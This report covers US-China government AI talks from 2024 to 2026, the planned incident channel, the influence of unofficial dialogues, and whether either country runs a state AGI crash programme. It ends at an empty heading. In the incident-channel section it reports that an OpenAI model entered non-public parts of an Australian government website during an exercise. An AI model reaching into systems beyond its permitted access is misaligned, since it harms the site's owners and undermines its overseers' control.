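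Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that each government already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons. In their view, the negotiators decided only when and where to announce this position.

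### Why the talks stopped and restarted

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and let the talks lapse. Someone who had urged his incoming team to continue them recalled that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem interested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. For more than a year, the two governments' AI negotiations were mainly about chips.

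On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. On 24 April a U.S. Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

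The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of the planned protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists and other non-state actors. Trump sounded less certain, telling Fox News that competitors would find it hard to agree on guardrails, though he said he wanted some.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during their eighth round of trade negotiations. 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese financial news report, names the two men as leaders of the session. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

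At the end of Xi's visit, the governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". The White House also claimed, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses the term "AI".

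China's foreign ministry separately announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). An AI accident involving a weapon might fall under either arrangement, and the published texts do not explain how the two would relate to each other.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Nine days earlier, Bessent said in a speech that the meeting would advance the new AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

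It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The round may have happened alongside the summit, since Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). But neither government appears to have announced such a session or published results from it by early December.

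The main result officials described is an understanding about military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

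Bessent's wording also varied. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A rule about *any* military decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a rule about *major* actions might cover only the order to start an attack. Without a text, neither government can show what the other accepted.

Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump also spoke of agreeing on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Trump's two positions are compatible, since he could accept an arrangement with China while rejecting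 global rules.

| Meeting | What governments published | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts of the talks | Private American complaints about the Chinese delegation |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China announced government talks on AI | Bessent: a protocol to keep advanced models from non-state actors |
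| Washington, September 2026 | Both announced a dialogue, another round and an incident channel | Bessent, in November: the dialogue should cover testing before release |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China called for human control of AI | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions. Trump: some joint guardrails |

### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks in 2026, but few of its details are public. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not publicly explained this, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after a warning. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher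 LaRoche worried that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A recent accident shows how this might happen. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company found no evidence that personal records were accessed. If the model had entered a Chinese government network instead, officials who discovered an American AI system there might reasonably have suspected American spies.

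A prompt call from Washington could calm them. But the U.S. government could call only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it, and if officials decided it was serious enough to admit to. China would learn from the warning something about what the model could do, and that an American company had failed to contain it.

The threshold for a warning is therefore hard to set. If it is low, each government will have to reveal many embarrassing failures by its own companies and will be tempted to stop reporting them. If it is high, the other side may discover an incident first and wonder why it was not warned.

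Officials must also be willing to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries already had a way to talk.

### Who represents each side

Most accounts of the Geneva talks blame a mismatch between the delegations. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American team. The Chinese foreign ministry department that deals with North America led China's team, and the ministries and regulators responsible for AI took part only in support.

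This reflected the two governments' different aims for the meeting. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the AI talks partly as a way to steady its relationship with the United States, much as it had used earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised discussion of security risks. A Chinese diplomat responsible for the whole relationship had good reason to bring up export controls, which an American technology official had no authority to trade away.

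Analysts disagree about how expert the Americans were. Singer describes them as technical experts, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, but Asia Society calls them generalists and thinks this is the main reason the talks did not continue after the change of president. Both descriptions could be fair, since Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy but neither ran an organisation that tested AI models.

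Among U.S. civilian agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing advanced models. Its agreements with companies are voluntary, and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The best American experts on nuclear risks are at the Energy Department, which has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024.

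China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. If the two governments wanted their testers to compare results, they would first have to agree on which Chinese institution should represent the others.

The 2026 talks solved one of the Geneva talks' problems, because Bessent and He Lifeng are both senior, have access to their presidents and already know each other from trade negotiations. But neither is an expert on AI, and Asia Society warned that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that wanted a role. Holding the dialogue within trade talks also means that the same people negotiate safety and chips, which makes it easier for either side to link the two. Many American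 supporters of the dialogue want to avoid that link.

### Evidence that unofficial talks had influence

If unofficial dialogues shaped the official talks, they should have left some trace. The same people might appear in both, officials might adopt a dialogue's topics or wording, or someone in government might credit a dialogue.

Different people led the official talks and the unofficial dialogues. Bessent managed a hedge fund before he joined the government, and He Lifeng made his career in economic planning. Their advisers have closer ties to the dialogues, especially in China. Asia Society reports that the Chinese foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including a Tsinghua University institute headed by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national committee on AI governance. The institute's honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed three IDAIS statements.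 Andrew Yao, a founder of IDAIS, also backed the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

Ideas from a dialogue could therefore reach Chinese diplomats quite easily. The American side has fewer visible connections. Brookings and the Hoover Institution briefed members of the Trump administration about the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, but according to Asia Society, U.S. officials, including those at CAISI, who would have the most to discuss with China's AI safety community, had not engaged seriously with it by mid-2026.

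The Lima statement on nuclear weapons most closely matches the content of the unofficial talks. By February 2024, nine months before Lima, the Brookings-Tsinghua group had agreed that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, after the November 2023 summit policy analysts recommended human control over nuclear weapons as an achievable early goal and also suggested sharing information about AI incidents. Both ideas later appeared in official agreements.

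This is suggestive, but each idea had other possible sources. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so American officials did not need a dialogue to think of it. They may have learned from the dialogue that Beijing would accept the same principle, which would have been useful to know before proposing it to Xi. A hotline is one of the first things diplomats suggest when they worry about accidents, and in May 2026 a senior U.S. official justified the AI channel by comparing it with existing ones.

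The agenda for the later talks partly matched proposals from a participant in unofficial talks. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel crisis exercises, work on shared terms and ways to communicate about incidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, summarises her proposals. Six months later, Bessent's plans included exchanges on testing and the incident channel, but not the exercises or the shared terms. Singer and several other analysts had also recommended exchanges on testing, so nobody can tell from the overlap whose advice, if anyone's, Bessent followed.

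A more unusual idea appearing in the official texts would be better evidence of influence. The dialogues have produced several, such as a glossary of military AI terms and the detailed IDAIS scheme for deciding which models need a safety case. None of these appears in the short texts that the governments published in September 2026. Officials may be using them in private, or the official talks may not have reached that level of detail.

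Public statements by officials crediting the dialogues are also hard to find. Most claims that dialogues helped prepare the official talks come from the people who organise or fund them, as with the Brookings article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Bessent credited the two presidents with the Shenzhen understanding. He did choose to give his 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track 2 dialogue, but that shows only that he values its members as an audience. Officials' silence is weak evidence against the dialogues' influence, because deniability is part of their appeal.

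Participants in the dialogues may also have failed to pass on what they learned. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in some of the unofficial exchanges, reports that the two sides meant different things by "AI safety". The Chinese mainly discussed existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about catastrophic risks and loss of control. The same difference had spoiled the Geneva meeting. If earlier dialogues had revealed this difference, their participants either did not warn the officials clearly enough or could not persuade them to change their plans.

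### Mythos and summit diplomacy

Alarm about Mythos explains the timing of the 2026 talks much better than unofficial talks do. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* cites officials who said that shared concern about the model had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's trip to Beijing. The Treasury put AI on the summit agenda 17 days after Anthropic announced the model. When Bessent explained why the countries should talk, he mentioned Mythos as a sudden jump in ability.

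The danger also gave Washington a practical reason to involve Beijing. In spring 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese companies might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. If they released a similar model that anyone could download, criminals could use it no matter how carefully American companies guarded theirs. If only the United States delayed its models for testing, Chinese companies would have more time to catch up.

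Mythos mainly changed minds in Washington. Some prominent Chinese experts had wanted official talks before then. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Fu has taken part in unofficial dialogues for years, so those dialogues may have helped keep the subject under discussion in Beijing. But her views may not come from those meetings, and the government may have had its own reasons to want talks.

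The presidents' wish for a calmer relationship probably mattered too. They met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen within about six months, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Leaders who meet so often need agreements to announce, and an AI dialogue is easy to agree to because it does not commit either side to change anything. Asia Society traces the dialogue to the trade negotiations that Trump had assigned to Bessent. Asia Times reports another explanation popular among Chinese commentators, that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. This does not fit well with Trump's repeated boast that the United States is far ahead, though he would be unlikely to admit such a fear.

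Unofficial dialogues were active both in 2025, when the Trump administration had little interest in official talks, and in 2026, when it changed its mind, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. They may still have made the change easier to act on. Singer thinks conditions were better than in 2024 partly because Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Chinese officials could now ask experts in their own country whether the American warnings were plausible. How much of this interest came from contact with foreign researchers is unknown.

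### What should the talks try to achieve?

Many American analysts want the talks to begin with a limited exchange of safety practices. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to discuss AI-aided hacking, AI-aided weapons building, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts could compare how they test for these dangers and keep models under control. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, also thinks cooperation might start with sharing technical information that isn't sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder this.

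Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls this approach "parallel". Each country adopts a safety measure because it considers it worthwhile, then tells the other what it has learned. Neither relies on a concession from the other for its own safety, so there is nothing to verify and no reason to cheat. For example, an American laboratory that checks whether its model can help design a pathogen reduces a danger to Americans whether or not Chinese laboratories do the same.

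The parallel approach works less well for safety measures that put a company at a disadvantage against its rivals. A company that delays its best model by six months may lose customers to a foreign rival that does not wait. Its government may then allow a shorter delay than it would if both countries waited. For such measures, each side has a reason to want a promise from the other.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, urging the two countries to explore coordinating how fast they develop the most advanced AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, published it shortly before the September talks. It also recommends that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research, which might create room to keep AI under human control despite the competition. If the main danger is that both countries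 are moving too fast, exchanging test methods will not be enough. But coordinating speed requires far more trust, and each side would need some way to check that the other was not secretly moving faster than agreed.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious for now. They doubt that arms control methods suit the talks, and would discuss red lines only after smaller exchanges had gradually built some trust. Their caution fits Trump's views, but if AI continues to advance as quickly as it has since 2024, the models that the experts meet to discuss may be obsolete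 before the two sides have built that trust.

Chinese experts also tend to favour narrow talks. Xiao called a sweeping framework unrealistic, and in September she argued for practical cooperation alongside competition (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the nuclear statement by inviting other nuclear powers to join and working out detailed rules for assessing risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

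Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts exchanges on incidents, testing methods and red teaming only if they are reciprocal. She wrote that China would not submit to risk assessments that the United States alone had defined. She also wants developing countries to have a say. Some Chinese analysts share this concern for a different reason, fearing that a two-power arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for those countries at the United Nations.

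Inspection is especially sensitive. Geopolitechs describes Chinese fears that joint tests could help American intelligence study China's leading companies. A "white-box" test, which lets testers examine a model's internal workings, could reveal trade secrets or government data. A "black-box" test, which shows only the model's answers, would reveal less but might miss hidden behaviour. Chinese sceptics also doubt that an agreement with one president would survive the next, and they can cite the fate of the Geneva talks as an example.

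Chinese analysts' most persistent objection concerns chips. They ask why they should believe that safety proposals are not another way to slow China down if American officials treat AI as a contest they must win and keep tightening export controls. Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep the controls out of the safety talks, and American officials largely did so in November 2026. But on the Monday before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but the move had given Chinese officials a new reason to doubt that chip controls and AI safety were separate subjects.

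## Is either government building an AGI Manhattan Project, and could it?

There is no public evidence that the United States or China has a secret crash programme, funded and run by the state, to build AGI. Both governments spend heavily on AI, and companies in both countries openly want to build AGI. The US government could probably create something close to such a programme through contracts with AI companies. Repeating the original Manhattan Project would be much harder, partly because companies are already trying to build AGI, whereas no company was building an atomic bomb in 1942.

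### From a forecast to an official recommendation

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI would cause a change of mood in government similar to the one at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In late February 2020 some American officials were still playing down the virus, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expected the change to come once AI did something frightening, such as hacking critical systems without human help, or once officials discovered how deeply Chinese spies had penetrated American AI labs.

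*Situational Awareness* describes a project in which the government would work with AI laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that included cloud computing companies. The army would not necessarily take over OpenAI. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed.

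His deadline has not passed, but one of the shocks he predicted has arguably happened. In April 2026, Claude Mythos's ability to find security flaws alarmed officials in Washington, who responded with talks and voluntary agreements rather than a national project. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because he also predicted that the government would do very little before suddenly doing a lot.

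The idea became an official proposal on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The commission's top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

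The commission made two specific suggestions. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the U.S. system for defence orders, which obliges a supplier to fill the government's order before anyone else's. The recommendation named no sum, deadline or lead agency. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the contracts to the executive branch.

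### What evidence did the commission give?

The commission's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains much evidence that China wants to lead in AI. It cites an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion. China also planned to increase its total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. The commission mentioned Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, as a precedent.

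None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. The commission also found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, so by the commission's own account, the United States would already be in the lead in a race.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), published the day the report came out. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report's 793 pages for support and found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommended that the United States race to build it. He also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

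A reader named Seth replied that people can misname a product and still be right that AGI matters. He also pointed out that Lovely relied partly on a Chinese plan from 2017, which could not show what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later. Seth doubted that China was racing yet, but thought it might start in response to the American proposal.

The commissioners may have had evidence that was not made public, because the commission receives classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a secret annex. But Kuiken's explanation makes that seem unlikely. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. By that reasoning, the United States should start a crash programme whatever China is doing.

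### What did Congress do?

Congress has not created the programme. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a more modest bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. That December, Congress included a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in its annual defence law.

The committee consists of senior defence officials, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Its members must forecast the development of AI and assess how far rivals have progressed, according to Lawfare. They will also write Pentagon policy on evaluating AGI and reducing its risks, according to a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws,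 gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for their report to Congress.

The same law required a centre at the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Congress acted on two of the concerns behind the proposal, surprise and espionage, without funding anyone to build AGI. The Pentagon committee could still recommend a larger effort when it reports.

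### Do the American programmes fit the label?

Stargate comes closest to the Manhattan Project in cost. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, but the initial investors were private companies or foreign funds: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI said it looked forward to developing AGI and presented the plan as a way to secure American leadership, so Stargate has an element of racing. However, the state does not control it. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, while the government has mainly made construction easier, for example by speeding up federal permits for data centres.

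The Genesis Mission has public money and official direction, but its goal is faster science, not AGI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an alliance of 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Even if the whole sum went to those projects, they would average only about $18 million each. The government also publicizes the mission rather than keeping it secret.

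People still use the name "Manhattan Project," however. *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) applies it to the Genesis Mission, although the article is mostly about who controls science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, nine months before the mission began.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord may give officials more influence over how companies develop AI, but it does not put the state in charge of building anything.

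| Programme | State funding | State control | Secrecy | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | None announced for construction | Low; companies run it | Low; the plan is public | Yes, against other companies and China |
| Genesis Mission | Yes, over $5 billion | Yes, with private partners | Low; the programme is public | For leadership in science, not to build AGI |
| White House Accord | None reported | Low; commitments are voluntary | Low; the accord is public | No; it concerns safety |

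The United States therefore has expensive private projects aimed at AGI and a much cheaper public one aimed at science. A foreign government could easily misread these projects, especially since the White House now says on its website that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." Because the administration uses that term for all AI, it may mean only that it wants American companies to lead the industry. On the same page, it predicts rewards for whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem", which sounds more like a contest for customers. A Chinese analyst who knew only the older meaning of "superintelligence" might think that Washington had announced a race to build AI far beyond human ability.

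The government is nevertheless getting more involved. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. According to Xiao, they treat AI safety as a national security issue and encourage close cooperation with companies on testing frontier models. The officials who do this work would be useful to an AGI project if a president ever wanted one.

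### What is China trying to build?

In its best-known AI plan, from 2017, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. Lovely argues that this is a target for ordinary industrial growth, since people who think AGI will transform the economy usually expect far larger sums. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the rest of the economy.

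American specialists mostly believe this emphasis on applications is sincere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the U.S. Capitol in September 2025. Speakers judged from public information that AGI mattered less to Chinese strategy than to Silicon Valley, but saw signs that Chinese leaders were paying more attention to it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted and funded the meeting, so the attendees may not have been typical of Washington.

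The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for the race, has since published a similar description. Its research paper *Two Loops* (2026) explains how Chinese factories that use AI collect industrial data, which companies can then use to improve the AI. Because open models need less computing power to run well, this strategy depends less on the most advanced chips. China could gain a large economic advantage this way without ever building AGI.

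Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser and dealt with Chinese leaders on AI, also thinks China is less focused on AGI. "They are not as AGI-pilled as the United States is," he told the Los Angeles Times for its May 2026 article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. He thought this explained why Chinese officials had found American warnings about loss of control rather abstract. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, said in the same article that the Chinese believe in "multiple races" rather than a single race to AGI.

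Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, disagrees. He thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, and he doubts its claims to have no interest in AGI. Leaders of top Chinese labs have complained about the shortage, and some have said they may never catch up with their American competitors.

Sullivan and Remler offer different explanations for some of the same behaviour. A government that did not care about AGI would concentrate on applications, but so might a government that wanted AGI and could not get enough chips. China's current spending pattern therefore cannot settle the argument. If China obtained many more advanced chips and still spread them across ordinary industries, Sullivan's explanation would look much stronger.

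The shortage is real, though it may matter less than it once did. In 2024 the commission cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Huawei's AI chips had improved, but some experts thought that many were faulty when made, which made them expensive. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says Chinese companies also lack money. He valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

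Yet when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to the best American systems, according to Xiao. American officials suspect that Chinese companies get some of this ability through distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. A country that can follow this closely has less need for a crash programme, at least until it wants to take the lead.

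Some Chinese companies want AGI. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have discussed it publicly, emphasizing long-term development and safety. Their statements are better evidence of what the companies want than of what the state wants. The Communist Party could adopt the same goal, but it has repeatedly told the public that AI must remain under human control.

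China's effort only partly matches the four features. The state pays for much of the chip industry and many computing centres, and it has more power over companies than Washington does. But companies build the leading models, and several publish them for anyone to download, which is the opposite of wartime secrecy. Officially, China is racing for industrial strength and independence from foreign technology.

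### Could China be hiding a programme?

Sheehan described American suspicions that China has a hidden AGI programme, but offered no evidence that one exists. Still, China has run secret weapons programmes before, so the suspicion is worth testing.

A hidden programme would need many chips. By 2024 leading American companies were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia processors. A cluster of 100,000 uses roughly 150 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Engineers could put it inside a mountain, but they would still need power lines and a way to get rid of the heat. The programme would also take scarce chips from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might notice they were missing.

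Project 596 suggests that foreign intelligence might find the site of a secret project but misjudge the work being done there. American satellites photographed the test site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly predicted China's first nuclear test less than three weeks before it took place. But American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, and China exploded a uranium one. With AI, an intelligence agency could similarly find a large data centre but guess wrongly whether it was being used to train an AGI or serve chatbots.

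A secret group of a few dozen people looking for better training methods would be much easier to hide, and either country may have one. Such a group could make an important discovery, but it would still need a large cluster to turn it into the most powerful AI system in the world.

### Does either government have the money and the chips?

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $35 billion in today's dollars. In its most expensive year, it took about 0.4 percent of U.S. output. The same share of today's output would be roughly $125 billion in that year alone. Stargate's planned spending averages about the same amount per year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI.

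A government that repeated the wartime effort in proportion would therefore invest less than the companies do. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is little more than 1 percent of what those four companies spent in one year. To dominate the field as it did in 1942, the U.S. government would need the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expects, and only Congress could provide them. Congress provided trillions during the pandemic, but voters could see that emergency for themselves.

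More money also wouldn't quickly produce more chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a new factory takes years to build. A DX rating would give a government project priority for chips but wouldn't increase the supply. Taking chips intended for OpenAI and Google would slow down the people most likely to build AGI. Using the companies' own data centres would make more sense, which is one reason to expect a joint venture.

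Electricity is easier for China, which builds power stations quickly, but chips are harder. The state can order banks and state-owned companies to invest, but this kind of investment has a mixed record. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the government funds meant to steer capital into fields such as AI fell short of their goals, partly because of poor management and fear of risk.

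### Would the companies and their staff cooperate?

The Defense Production Act gives the president strong powers to make companies fill government orders first, but U.S. law gives him weaker powers to take ownership of them. After President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI companies, but it would have to compensate the owners. At the valuation Sheehan gave, OpenAI alone would cost more than 20 times as much as the Manhattan Project did in today's money.

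Contracts avoid most of these problems, and the companies might welcome them. Kuiken pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo also relied on contracts with industry. But DuPont built plants for a purpose the government had chosen, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their own products, investors and plans for AGI, so they can bargain over the terms.

Their staff can bargain too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. AI companies have since become much more willing to work with the armed forces, but staff would have to accept more to join a secret AGI project, where Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many leading researchers in the United States were born abroad, including in China, and might fail the vetting or refuse it.

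Fear of Nazi Germany persuaded many scientists to accept such conditions in the 1940s. Joseph Rotblat, who later helped found Pugwash, left the Manhattan Project after learning in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb, but few of his colleagues followed him. AGI researchers who doubted that China was racing might leave in larger numbers, and the rich ones could afford to quit.

AI itself may weaken the employees' position. Aschenbrenner predicts that by the time a company has superintelligence, AI will have replaced most of its employees, so those in charge would not need their cooperation. If he is right, a government that waited to take over a company would depend less on its staff, but it would also be taking over a far more powerful technology in a hurry.

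### Could anyone keep it secret?

An AGI project would begin with products that people all over the world already use, whereas the Manhattan Project began before most people had heard of nuclear fission. If a leading company stopped releasing models, or its best-known researchers disappeared from public life, rivals would notice at once. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar silence in 1942, when American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

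The speakers at the Capitol meeting thought a centralised, state-led project would be infeasible, partly because the original Manhattan Project depended on secrecy and government dominance, whereas AI research is largely open, international and private. This is a convincing reason to doubt that a government could hide a programme's existence. It is less convincing for particular results, because companies already keep their newest training methods and model weights secret.

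Even the original Manhattan Project did not keep its main secrets from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies inside Los Alamos passed on detailed information about the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. A thief could copy an AI model's weights in far less time than Soviet engineers took to build a plutonium plant.

### How would a government know that it had won?

There is no agreed test for when AGI has been achieved, whereas the scientists at the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 knew within seconds that their bomb worked. The commission defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive field, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely complained that this leaves it unclear whether a system that only equalled people would count.

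The Capitol speakers offered other definitions. One speaker described millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another emphasised machines that could deceive whole governments, and a third required AI that could automate AI research. A country might meet one of these definitions years before another. Its government could then claim victory too early, or keep racing because officials had adopted a harder definition.

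Automating AI research would be the most practical goal, because observers could measure how much faster the research was going. But progress would probably be gradual, with no single day when a president could announce the project was complete.

### How good is the comparison with nuclear weapons?

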